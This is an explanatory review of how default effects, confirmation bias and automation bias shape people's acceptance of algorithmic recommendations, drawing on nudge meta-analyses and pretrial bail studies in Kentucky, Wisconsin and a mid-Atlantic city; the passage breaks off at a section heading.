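# How Default Effects and Confirmation Bias Shape Acceptance of AI Recommendations in High-Stakes Decisions

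## Default effects, confirmation bias and how acceptance of advice is measured

Courts, hospitals and police forces give their staff software that recommends whether to release a defendant, refer a patient or search an address. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. Whether that person follows the software depends partly on how good it is and partly on two habits of judgment. People tend to leave a preset option in place (the default effect) and to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias).

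Default effects and confirmation bias can both lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, and confirmation bias can also lead them to reject a correct one. But accepting advice can be sensible, as when a doctor follows a suggestion from a system with a better record than her own. To an observer, she looks the same as a colleague who clicked "accept" without reading. Telling them apart requires fairly strict definitions and the right measurements.

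### The default effect

A default is the option that takes effect, or that people treat as the expected choice, unless someone acts to change it. The default effect is the increase in an option's uptake caused by making it the default, with the information and the available options held fixed. In organ donation, the textbook case, some forms ask people to tick a box if they want to be donors, and others ask them to tick it if they don't. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) recount a famous comparison in which sign-up rates were in the high nineties per cent in countries with the second arrangement and far lower in countries with the first.

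Countries differ in many ways besides the wording of a form, so that well-known comparison is limited evidence of a default effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues therefore collected 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from studies that directly compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within them), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

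The usual account is that preset options influence choices through effort, endorsement and endowment. Keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it takes some, and occasionally a lot. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. People also read the default as a hint about what the form's designer thinks they should do, and the hint carries less weight when they distrust the designer. Finally, people treat the default as what they already have and judge the alternatives against it. Since losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, giving up the default feels worse than getting the alternative feels good.

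Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design would trigger each channel. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or more endowment. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against effort as a cause because hardly any of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. The scores were also rough guesses from study descriptions, and the endowment result was no longer statistically significant under an alternative estimation method.

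When the default is an AI recommendation, the effect of the default is hard to separate from the effect of endorsement, because a recommendation is itself an endorsement. A study that compares doctors who have an AI system with doctors who have none changes both the information they see and the option that is easiest to choose, so it cannot isolate a default effect. An experiment that isolates it has to show every doctor the same recommendation and preselect it for only some of them. Even then, part of the measured effect may reflect reasonable judgment, since a doctor may infer, perhaps correctly, that competent people had a reason for preselecting that option in the hospital's software.

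### Where defaults fail or backfire

The 58 results behind the average of 0.68 varied widely. Of these, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were negative. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones, but this difference explained little of the remaining variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites later policy studies in which making donation the default did not raise donations.

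*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) examines the two reversals. In one, fewer patients turned up for a repeat colonoscopy when the clinic preset the date. In the other, fewer parents answering a hypothetical question consented to have their sons vaccinated at school against human papillomavirus when consent was the default. Both defaults protected people against a rare harm but were certain to inconvenience them. Roth and colleagues suspected that experience turns people against defaults of this kind.

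They tested the idea with an online game of 100 rounds. In each round, participants chose between two options, one of them labelled as the recommended default for most users, and then saw what both would have paid. For one group, the default always paid slightly more. For the other, it paid one point less than the alternative in 90% of rounds and ten points more in the remaining 10%, which made it slightly better on average. In the version where the computer preselected the default, 90% of participants kept it in the first round. By the third round, that figure had fallen to 38% in the second group. Over the whole game, it averaged 33% in that group and 89% in the group whose default always paid more. The two options swapped sides at random, so ignoring the label would have produced 50%, which means the second group was actively avoiding the option that was better on average.

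Roth and colleagues favour the explanation that people rely on a handful of remembered cases. A sample of five past rounds has only a 41% chance of containing an event that happens one time in ten. The same explanation might apply to software that recommends caution against rare disasters, since on most days the caution will have been unnecessary. Participants in the game, though, learned at once what the rejected option would have paid, which a judge or a doctor seldom does. Roth and colleagues' model also predicts that the reversal would disappear if the options stayed in fixed places, so that people could find the risky one without the label.

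### The dispute over publication bias

Average effects like 0.68 are based on published studies, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias with a method that looks for gaps in the pattern of results and fills them in. It suggested that eight studies were missing, all with large effects, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution about their bias checks because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

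The argument became much sharper in 2022, when it widened to nudges, a class of interventions that includes defaults. A nudge changes how a choice is presented to steer people without forbidding anything or much altering the incentives. Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that supply information, the evidence favoured no average effect. For nudges that alter the structure of the choice, which would naturally include defaults, the evidence was inconclusive, with an adjusted estimate of 0.12 and a range from zero to 0.43. A second team, using a different correction, also arrived at an average of about zero.

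*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis on the psychology replication blog Replication Index, traces the near-zero figure to an assumption in both corrections that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. But 91% of the observed effects are positive, and a bell curve centred on zero can only fit such data if many negative results went unpublished. The other possibility is that the true effects are lopsided, with many nudges doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the two corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction still have average effects of 0.26 and 0.44.

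Data Colada, a blog on research methods, had already objected to averaging such different interventions at all, and Maier's team agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was an important issue. They had allowed in their original letter that some nudges might work. The dispute continued in May 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues corrected for publication bias and again drew the sceptical conclusion, this time for climate behaviour, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

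This evidence undermines the use of 0.68, or 27 points, as a forecast for a new setting, though it doesn't show that defaults have no effect. A judge deciding about someone else's liberty is in a very different position from a shopper choosing a product, so the size of a default effect in a courtroom has to be estimated from courtroom data.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust or weight evidence more than is warranted because it fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) stresses that it is mostly unwitting. People with confirmation bias believe they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a defence lawyer who deliberately presents only the helpful facts. Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form, which appears even in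 puzzles where people have no stake in the answer.

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it. Nickerson describes studies by Deanna Kuhn in which people who were asked to recall their theory and the evidence about it remembered the two as fitting together better than they had. Sometimes they misremembered the evidence, and sometimes the theory.

A little probability shows where the error lies. How much an observation D should move someone towards a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio

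P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

that is, how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. People often attend only to the top half. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of patients who have the suspected disease and in 75% of patients who don't. A doctor who thinks "this is just what I would expect to see" is correct, and has learned almost nothing. The ratio is 1.07, and a suspicion that stood at 50% should rise to just under 52%.

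The classic demonstration of biased search is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. He asked them to discover it by writing down more sets of three numbers and giving a reason for each. After every set, he told them whether it fitted the rule, and they were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

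One 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All fitted Wason's rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. Wason told her that was wrong. She tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, which was wrong too. After 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6, she proposed that the gaps were equal, which for sets like hers is the same idea reworded. She offered another version of it before trying 1, 4, 9, which broke her pattern but fitted the rule, and she found the answer after 17 minutes.

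Only six of the 29 got the rule right at their first announcement. Those six had tried eight sets on average first, and many of their sets did not fit the ideas they had written down. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had averaged fewer than four sets, nearly all of which fit their own guess. Even after Wason told people that their rule was false, more than half of the next sets they tried still followed it.

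*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) makes the best-known case that this habit is often a good one in realistic conditions. It describes a "positive test strategy", in which people check a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a yes. In Wason's puzzle this can never expose the error, because every sequence that fits the guess ("increasing by two") also fits the true rule ("increasing"). Wason built the task that way. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers" and the guess were still "increasing by two", the same strategy would work at once, since 1, 3, 5 would get a no. Klayman and Ha seem to be right about the logic, and their argument narrows what Wason's result can support. People do look mainly where they expect a yes, but whether that harms them depends on how their guess relates to the truth, which they usually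 can't know in advance.

The classic study of biased interpretation is Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), which Guess and Coppock (2020) describe in detail and repeated. Lord and his colleagues picked 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, along with criticisms of the methods, and rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The experimenters rotated which research method came with which conclusion, so the quality of the methods cannot explain the pattern.

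Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure on 118 people online and got similar ratings, but they interpret the results differently. Lord and his colleagues had concluded that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, but all their students read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for one side or the other, both camps moved towards the evidence they had received. People can rate a study lower because it disagrees with them and still learn from it. Similarly, a user's complaint that AI software got a case wrong does not show that the software had no influence on the decision.

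### Automation bias, anchoring and discounted advice

Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, so that errors in the advice pass into the decision. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss something because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, tested how people use an automated aid in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students tracked a moving target, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that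 the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for the others. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 82% when it was 94%, so excessive trust is a poor explanation for their errors. Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer aids and lead to remedies that don't work. Divided attention may also explain the errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, links complacency about automation to conditions in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they did in Skitka's simulator.

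Automation bias overlaps with the default effect, but a default can sway someone who has checked everything and is still undecided, whereas automation bias involves a failure to check. Unlike confirmation bias, it requires no prior opinion; Skitka's students had none about the next gauge reading. Health Education England's guidance for clinicians, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, uses "confirmation bias" only for uncritical acceptance of AI output that agrees with the clinician's intuition, and "rejection bias" for dismissing output that contradicts it. Under the broader definition used here, both are confirmation bias if the reaction goes beyond what the evidence warrants.

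Anchoring pulls a judgment towards a value seen beforehand. It doesn't require a preset option or a belief to defend. A radiologist who would have put the chance of cancer at 60% might say 45% after seeing a machine's figure of 30%, even if the answer box starts empty.

The discounting of advice runs in the opposite direction: people give another's opinion less weight than its accuracy deserves, and their own opinion more. For numerical estimates, researchers express the weight as

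(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A radiologist who moves her estimate from 60 to 45 after seeing an AI estimate of 30 has given the advice a weight of one half. If the AI is as accurate as she is and their errors are unrelated, that weight is about right. If she moves only to 57, the weight is one tenth, and she is discounting the advice. Unlike confirmation bias, discounting does not require her to favour particular conclusions. She may give less weight to everyone else's estimates, including those close to her own.

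### What each mechanism predicts

Suppose doctors record a diagnosis, see the AI's diagnosis, and then sign off on a final one, with the software preselecting the AI's answer for a random half of the doctors. A default effect would raise acceptance in that half, whether the advice was right or wrong, welcome or unwelcome. With confirmation bias, doctors would accept congruent advice, which matches their own first diagnosis, more readily than incongruent advice, which contradicts it, with or without preselection.

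When the AI agrees with the doctor, default effects and confirmation bias both favor accepting its recommendation. This does no harm if both are right, but if they have made the same mistake, the AI falsely confirms the doctor's judgment and the screen is already set to accept it. When the AI disagrees, the default favors its recommendation while confirmation bias favors the doctor's original judgment, so the two effects can cancel out. For example, if preselection raises acceptance of unwelcome advice by fifteen percentage points and attachment to the first diagnosis lowers it by fifteen, the overall acceptance rate will be the same as for doctors with neither tendency.

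If people accept advice more often when it matches their own judgment, that does not prove they are biased. Accepting such advice requires no change of mind, so anybody will do it often, and a person who is usually right has some reason to trust a source that agrees with them. Recommendations can also influence decisions without default effects or confirmation bias, by changing the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. For example, a judge may face less blame for a release that goes wrong if official advice supported it.

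### Why an acceptance rate proves little

Studies and official evaluations often report an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the person's final decision follows. The rest are overrides. For example, two readers might each accept 95 of an AI's answers in 100 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 90 right.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 85 |
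| Right answers overridden | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 5 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Correct final decisions | 95 | 85 |

Because the cases are yes-or-no, overriding a wrong answer always gives a right one, and overriding a right answer always gives a wrong one. Readers A and B each override five answers. Reader A is right every time and makes 95 correct decisions, while Reader B is wrong every time and makes 85, fewer than the 90 that accepting everything would give. A reader who accepts 95 answers, *a* of them right, makes 2*a* − 85 correct decisions. Since *a* can be anything from 85 to 90, the same acceptance rate is compatible with any odd-numbered score from 85 to 95. Reader A comes closer to appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but still accepts five wrong answers.

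Counting matches can also overstate acceptance. A hypothetical Reader C never looks at the AI's answers, is right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. C's decisions will match the AI's whenever both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which is 82% of cases. An evaluator who counted matches would report that C accepts 82% of the advice. To find out what the advice changed, a researcher needs to know what the same person, or a comparable group, would have decided without it. Judging whether the change was for the better also requires knowing the right answer, which is often missing in bail cases because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

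## Bail judges in Kentucky: what a recommendation adds to a risk score

Courts often introduce a risk score and a recommendation at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes judges' decisions. The score predicts how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. The recommendation is a course of action based on that risk, so it also depends on how much risk somebody is willing to accept. Kentucky introduced the two separately. Its judges already had risk scores in June 2011, when a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for every defendant scored as low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this natural experiment to estimate what the recommendation added.

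### The bail call

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, works through a checklist and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge hears about the defendant and the alleged offence and sets bail in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant has to pay it to leave jail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so no bondsman can put up the money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

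The checklist had 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous misdemeanour conviction two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the state's jail and prison population. It recommended what Albright calls lenient bail, which requires no payment, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough. In a policy brief on the reform, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe release as the "presumptive default".

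The law called for lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in less than a third of all cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set its cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. The same scores could be used with either cutoff, and choosing between them is a policy decision that data on past defendants can't settle.

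### Comparing defendants before and after the law

Albright's first method, differences-in-differences, compares the change in the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk cases, which did not. Subtracting the second change from the first removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as judges becoming more lenient overall. The estimate is correct if the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

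The data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. Albright left out offences for which the law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed at the same time as the advice.

The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk cases, from a baseline of 31%, a relative increase of roughly 50%. There was no similar rise for high-risk cases. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13, including by 14.8 percentage points at a score of 0, from a baseline of 60%, and by 10.1 percentage points at a score of 13, from a baseline of 18%.

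The main weakness is the short run of data before the law. Kentucky had adjusted its formula in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of data to check whether the two groups were moving in parallel. They were, but such a short period is limited evidence.

### Defendants on either side of the line

The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, focuses on the boundary between 13 and 14 points. Defendants on either side of it have almost the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 lenient bail was recommended only for those with 13 points or fewer. In that period, scoring just below the boundary raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points.

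Two other differences explain part of that gap. A defendant with 13 points is labeled "moderate" and one with 14 is labeled "high", and judges react to the label. Defendants just above the line are also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Defendants with 14 points received lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is an increase of about 40%.

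### Judges who had ignored the scores

The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could leave out of the call before June 2011. If some judges were hearing risk levels for the first time, part of the measured effect came from the prediction rather than the recommendation.

Albright estimated how often judges used the risk label before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there, but the recommendation does not, because neither group had one before the law and both had the same one afterwards. Being labelled low instead of moderate raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label matters equally to all judges who hear it, the ratio of those effects (7.9 / 9.9) implies that judges were already using it in 80% of cases before the law.

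The other 20% of cases contaminate the estimate at the upper boundary. If L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", in percentage points, the effect of the recommendation is

6.2 − 0.20 × L.

Nobody can observe L directly, but the old gap of 6.5 points was 80% of L plus the effect of the felony convictions. If a felony record doesn't make judges more lenient, L is at most 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1 points. The recommendation therefore increased the rate of lenient bail for these marginal defendants by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 30–40%.

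That range treats the 80% as known, but the 80% is itself uncertain. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant, so the true share could be 100% or well below 80%. If judges had used risk levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would be consistent with the recommendation having no effect at this boundary.

A simpler check doesn't depend on the 80% figure. In about 7% of cases, the charge was a misdemeanour and the defendant had no points on the checklist. The judge could see at once that these defendants were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%, which is hard to explain by anything the judge learned about risk.

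### What the result rules out

Albright's results are strong evidence that a recommendation does more than convey a prediction, because it changed the decisions of judges who already had the prediction. They are weaker evidence for any particular explanation of that effect. The law endorsed release, made it the expected choice and required a reason for anything else, so all three of the usual channels for default effects (endorsement, endowment and effort) could have contributed.

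Albright prefers an explanation based on blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see the mistake when a judge jails someone harmless. Before the law took effect, the judge alone answered for a bad release. Afterwards, as Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". On this account, judges who grant lenient bail more often after the law are responding sensibly to the prospect of less blame, and have not learned anything new about defendants.

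### How advice moves the threshold for release

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general model. A judge must either release or detain a defendant. The model has two basic costs:

- cI is the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well.
- cII is the cost of releasing someone who goes on to commit misconduct.

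Let p be the judge's estimate of the probability of misconduct, after taking account of everything known about the case, including anything the advice reveals. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × cII, and detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cI. Release is at least as good when

p ≤ cI / (cI + cII).

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost that the judge bears only after going against the advice and turning out to be wrong. ΔII is the extra cost of releasing someone against "detain" advice when that person commits misconduct. ΔI is the extra cost of detaining someone against "release" advice when that person would have behaved well. With "detain" advice, the threshold for release falls to

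cI / (cI + cII + ΔII),

and with "release" advice it rises to

(cI + ΔI) / (cI + cII + ΔI).

Suppose a bad release is three times as serious as an unnecessary detention, so cI = 1 and cII = 3, and let ΔII = 2 and ΔI = 1. The threshold is 0.25 without advice, 0.17 with "detain" advice and 0.40 with "release" advice.

| Judge's estimate of risk | No advice | "Detain" advice | "Release" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
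| 10% | Release | Release | Release |
| 20% | Release | **Detain** | Release |
| 30% | Detain | Detain | **Release** |
| 50% | Detain | Detain | Detain |

For the defendant with a 20% risk, release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and detention 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the judge should release. With "detain" advice, a bad release means a loss of 5 for the judge instead of 3. Release then seems to have an expected loss of 1.0, and the judge detains the defendant. For the defendant with a 30% risk, detention has an expected loss of 0.7 and release 0.9, so the judge should detain. But "release" advice doubles the judge's expected loss from detaining someone harmless, from 0.7 to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant. The advice doesn't change the decision for the defendants at 10% and 50%.

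Both changed decisions are mistakes by the judge's own standards, since p already includes the algorithm's information. They waste the judge's private knowledge, such as something the defendant said in court. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the more judges personally stand to lose by departing from a recommendation, the more they follow it and the worse their decisions are on average. If they stand to lose enough and the algorithm is poor enough, giving no advice would be better.

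### Blame, loss aversion and conflicting goals

The model fits Kentucky somewhat awkwardly. The advice there was to release, so in McLaughlin and Spiess's version it must work through ΔI, the extra cost of wrongly detaining someone. Yet they note that judges rarely face scrutiny for this mistake. In Albright's model, the recommendation instead lowers the cost of a bad release. In the example above, if following "release" advice cut the judge's cost of a bad release from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would be 1 / (1 + 1.5), which is again 0.40. Release rates alone can't show which version is right.

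McLaughlin and Spiess show that ordinary loss aversion would also produce these extra costs, even without blame. If a judge compares each outcome with what following the advice would have brought, and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, then ΔI = (λ − 1) × cI and ΔII = (λ − 1) × cII. If losses count double, "detain" advice would lower the threshold in the example to 0.14. The cause matters because legal protection for judges who depart from advice might relieve a fear of blame but would do little about loss aversion.

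So far the judge and the designer of the advice have agreed about cI and cII. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when the two disagree, the pull of a recommendation can improve decisions from the designer's point of view. An elected judge who fears bad headlines might give a bad release nine times the weight of an unnecessary detention, which makes the threshold 0.10. "Release" advice with ΔI = 1 would raise the threshold to 0.18, closer to the 0.25 that the legislature wants. This may describe Kentucky better, since the legislature passed the law because it thought judges were jailing too many people. Whether the judges' response is a bias or a correction then depends on whose weighting of the two errors is right.

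### Withholding uncertain advice

When judges' tendency to follow advice does harm, McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving less advice. If judges are too reluctant to overrule "detain" advice, the algorithm should recommend detention less often than it would choose it if it were making the decision itself. Better still, it can have a third response, "don't know", for the cases in which it is least certain. The judge then decides those cases with no advice to overrule.

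In one worked example, the algorithm and the judge each have a different number between 0 and 1, and releasing the defendant turns out badly if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose the judge is not afraid to depart from advice. If the algorithm can recommend only release or detention, it does best to recommend release when its number is at most 1/2. If it can also stay neutral, it should recommend release up to 1/3, stay neutral up to 2/3, and recommend detention above that. When the judge is afraid to overrule a recommendation to detain, both of these cut-offs move up, so the algorithm recommends detention in fewer cases.

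Adding a neutral response to two-way advice also gives the judge more information, so some benefit is unsurprising. More surprisingly, McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a system displays full risk scores, hiding a narrow band of scores around the threshold can reduce distortion enough to outweigh the lost information. Losing that information could only hurt a judge who had no fear of departing from advice. But with a threshold of 0.25, a judge learns little from a score of 26% except that the case is close, and may still read it as an instruction to detain.

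All this assumes that judges don't take silence as advice. Kentucky offers a little evidence, since its law didn't address high-risk defendants and judges could have read that as a hint to be strict. Lenient bail for these defendants hardly changed, but it was already rare and had little room to fall. The model can't show whether withholding advice improves real people's decisions, which would have to be tested in experiments.

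### Elections as a test of the blame explanation

If judges follow advice to protect themselves, they should follow it more closely when their jobs are at risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using a round of competitive partisan elections. Judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Their temporary caution made little difference to rates of pretrial misconduct. Of the 55 judges in the sample, 17 faced re-election in 2017. According to the paper's online appendix, the two groups otherwise made similar decisions, releasing 68% and 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

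The blame explanation predicts this pattern, and the quick return to normal makes it unlikely that the judges had learned to trust the algorithm. But they might have become tougher in general, whatever the advice. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches. In the model, an approaching election could raise ΔII, the extra cost of a bad release against advice, or cII, the cost of any bad release. Raising cII from 3 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.17, the same drop that "detain" advice produced in the example. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to compare equally risky defendants with and without "detain" advice, before and during the campaign.

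Overrides are similarly lopsided in immigration detention. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy* (2024) found that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, since a mistaken release is the error that gets noticed, but so would confirmation bias among officers who already favoured detention. Releases fell by half when the agency removed the release recommendations, but Albright points out that the risk predictions changed at the same time.

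Judges can also use advice to defend decisions they have already made. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly because of public scrutiny.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky effect is large, but it comes from one state. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller effect from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The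 researchers could therefore calculate the recommendation for every case, even when the judge didn't see it.

| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Advice was cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Advice was signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

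In the trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases where the judge hadn't seen it. When the judge had seen it, the figure was about 24.5%. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so most of the agreement would have happened without it.

As the last row of the table shows, seeing the advice made almost no difference to how often the Wisconsin judge set cash bail overall. But it did lead the judge to set cash bail more often when the formula recommended it and less often when it didn't. In Kentucky, the recommendation made judges more lenient overall, as its one-sided design was meant to. The Wisconsin judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial doesn't show how much of the small shift came from each.

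Despite the shift, judges made wrong decisions at the same rate with and without the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or grants a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

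### Who should have followed the advice?

The opposite finding comes from a large mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. They did pay attention to the tool, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points where its advice switched from release to detain. (The score on the judge's report rose from 5 to 6 at the same point, so the drop combines a prediction with a recommendation, the mixture that Albright was trying to separate.)

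To evaluate the overrides fairly, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge could agree with the algorithm about who was risky but prefer to release more or fewer people. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. The better choice of whom to release was the one that led to less misconduct.

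That comparison lacks some outcomes, because the rule would release some people whom the judges had jailed. To estimate them, the researchers used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. For each score cut-off, they looked at how misconduct rose as judges released a larger share of the defendants below it, and extended that pattern to a hypothetical judge who released all of them. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually didn't have to extend the pattern far.

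On average, the defendants judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Like the hypothetical Readers A and B, the better and worse judges overrode advice at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the worse judges, but not the better ones, released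 fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony.

This makes a decent case that most judges in that city should have deferred to the algorithm more. Similar evidence comes from RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, which found that judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending.

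The Wisconsin algorithm may have lost to the judge because it was tested differently, though the tool and the place also differed. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm had to match each judge's release rate, so the comparison tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still set its threshold for recommending cash bail too low. Deferring to its ranking would then be sensible, but deferring to its recommendations would send too many people to jail.

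### Why jailing rates barely moved

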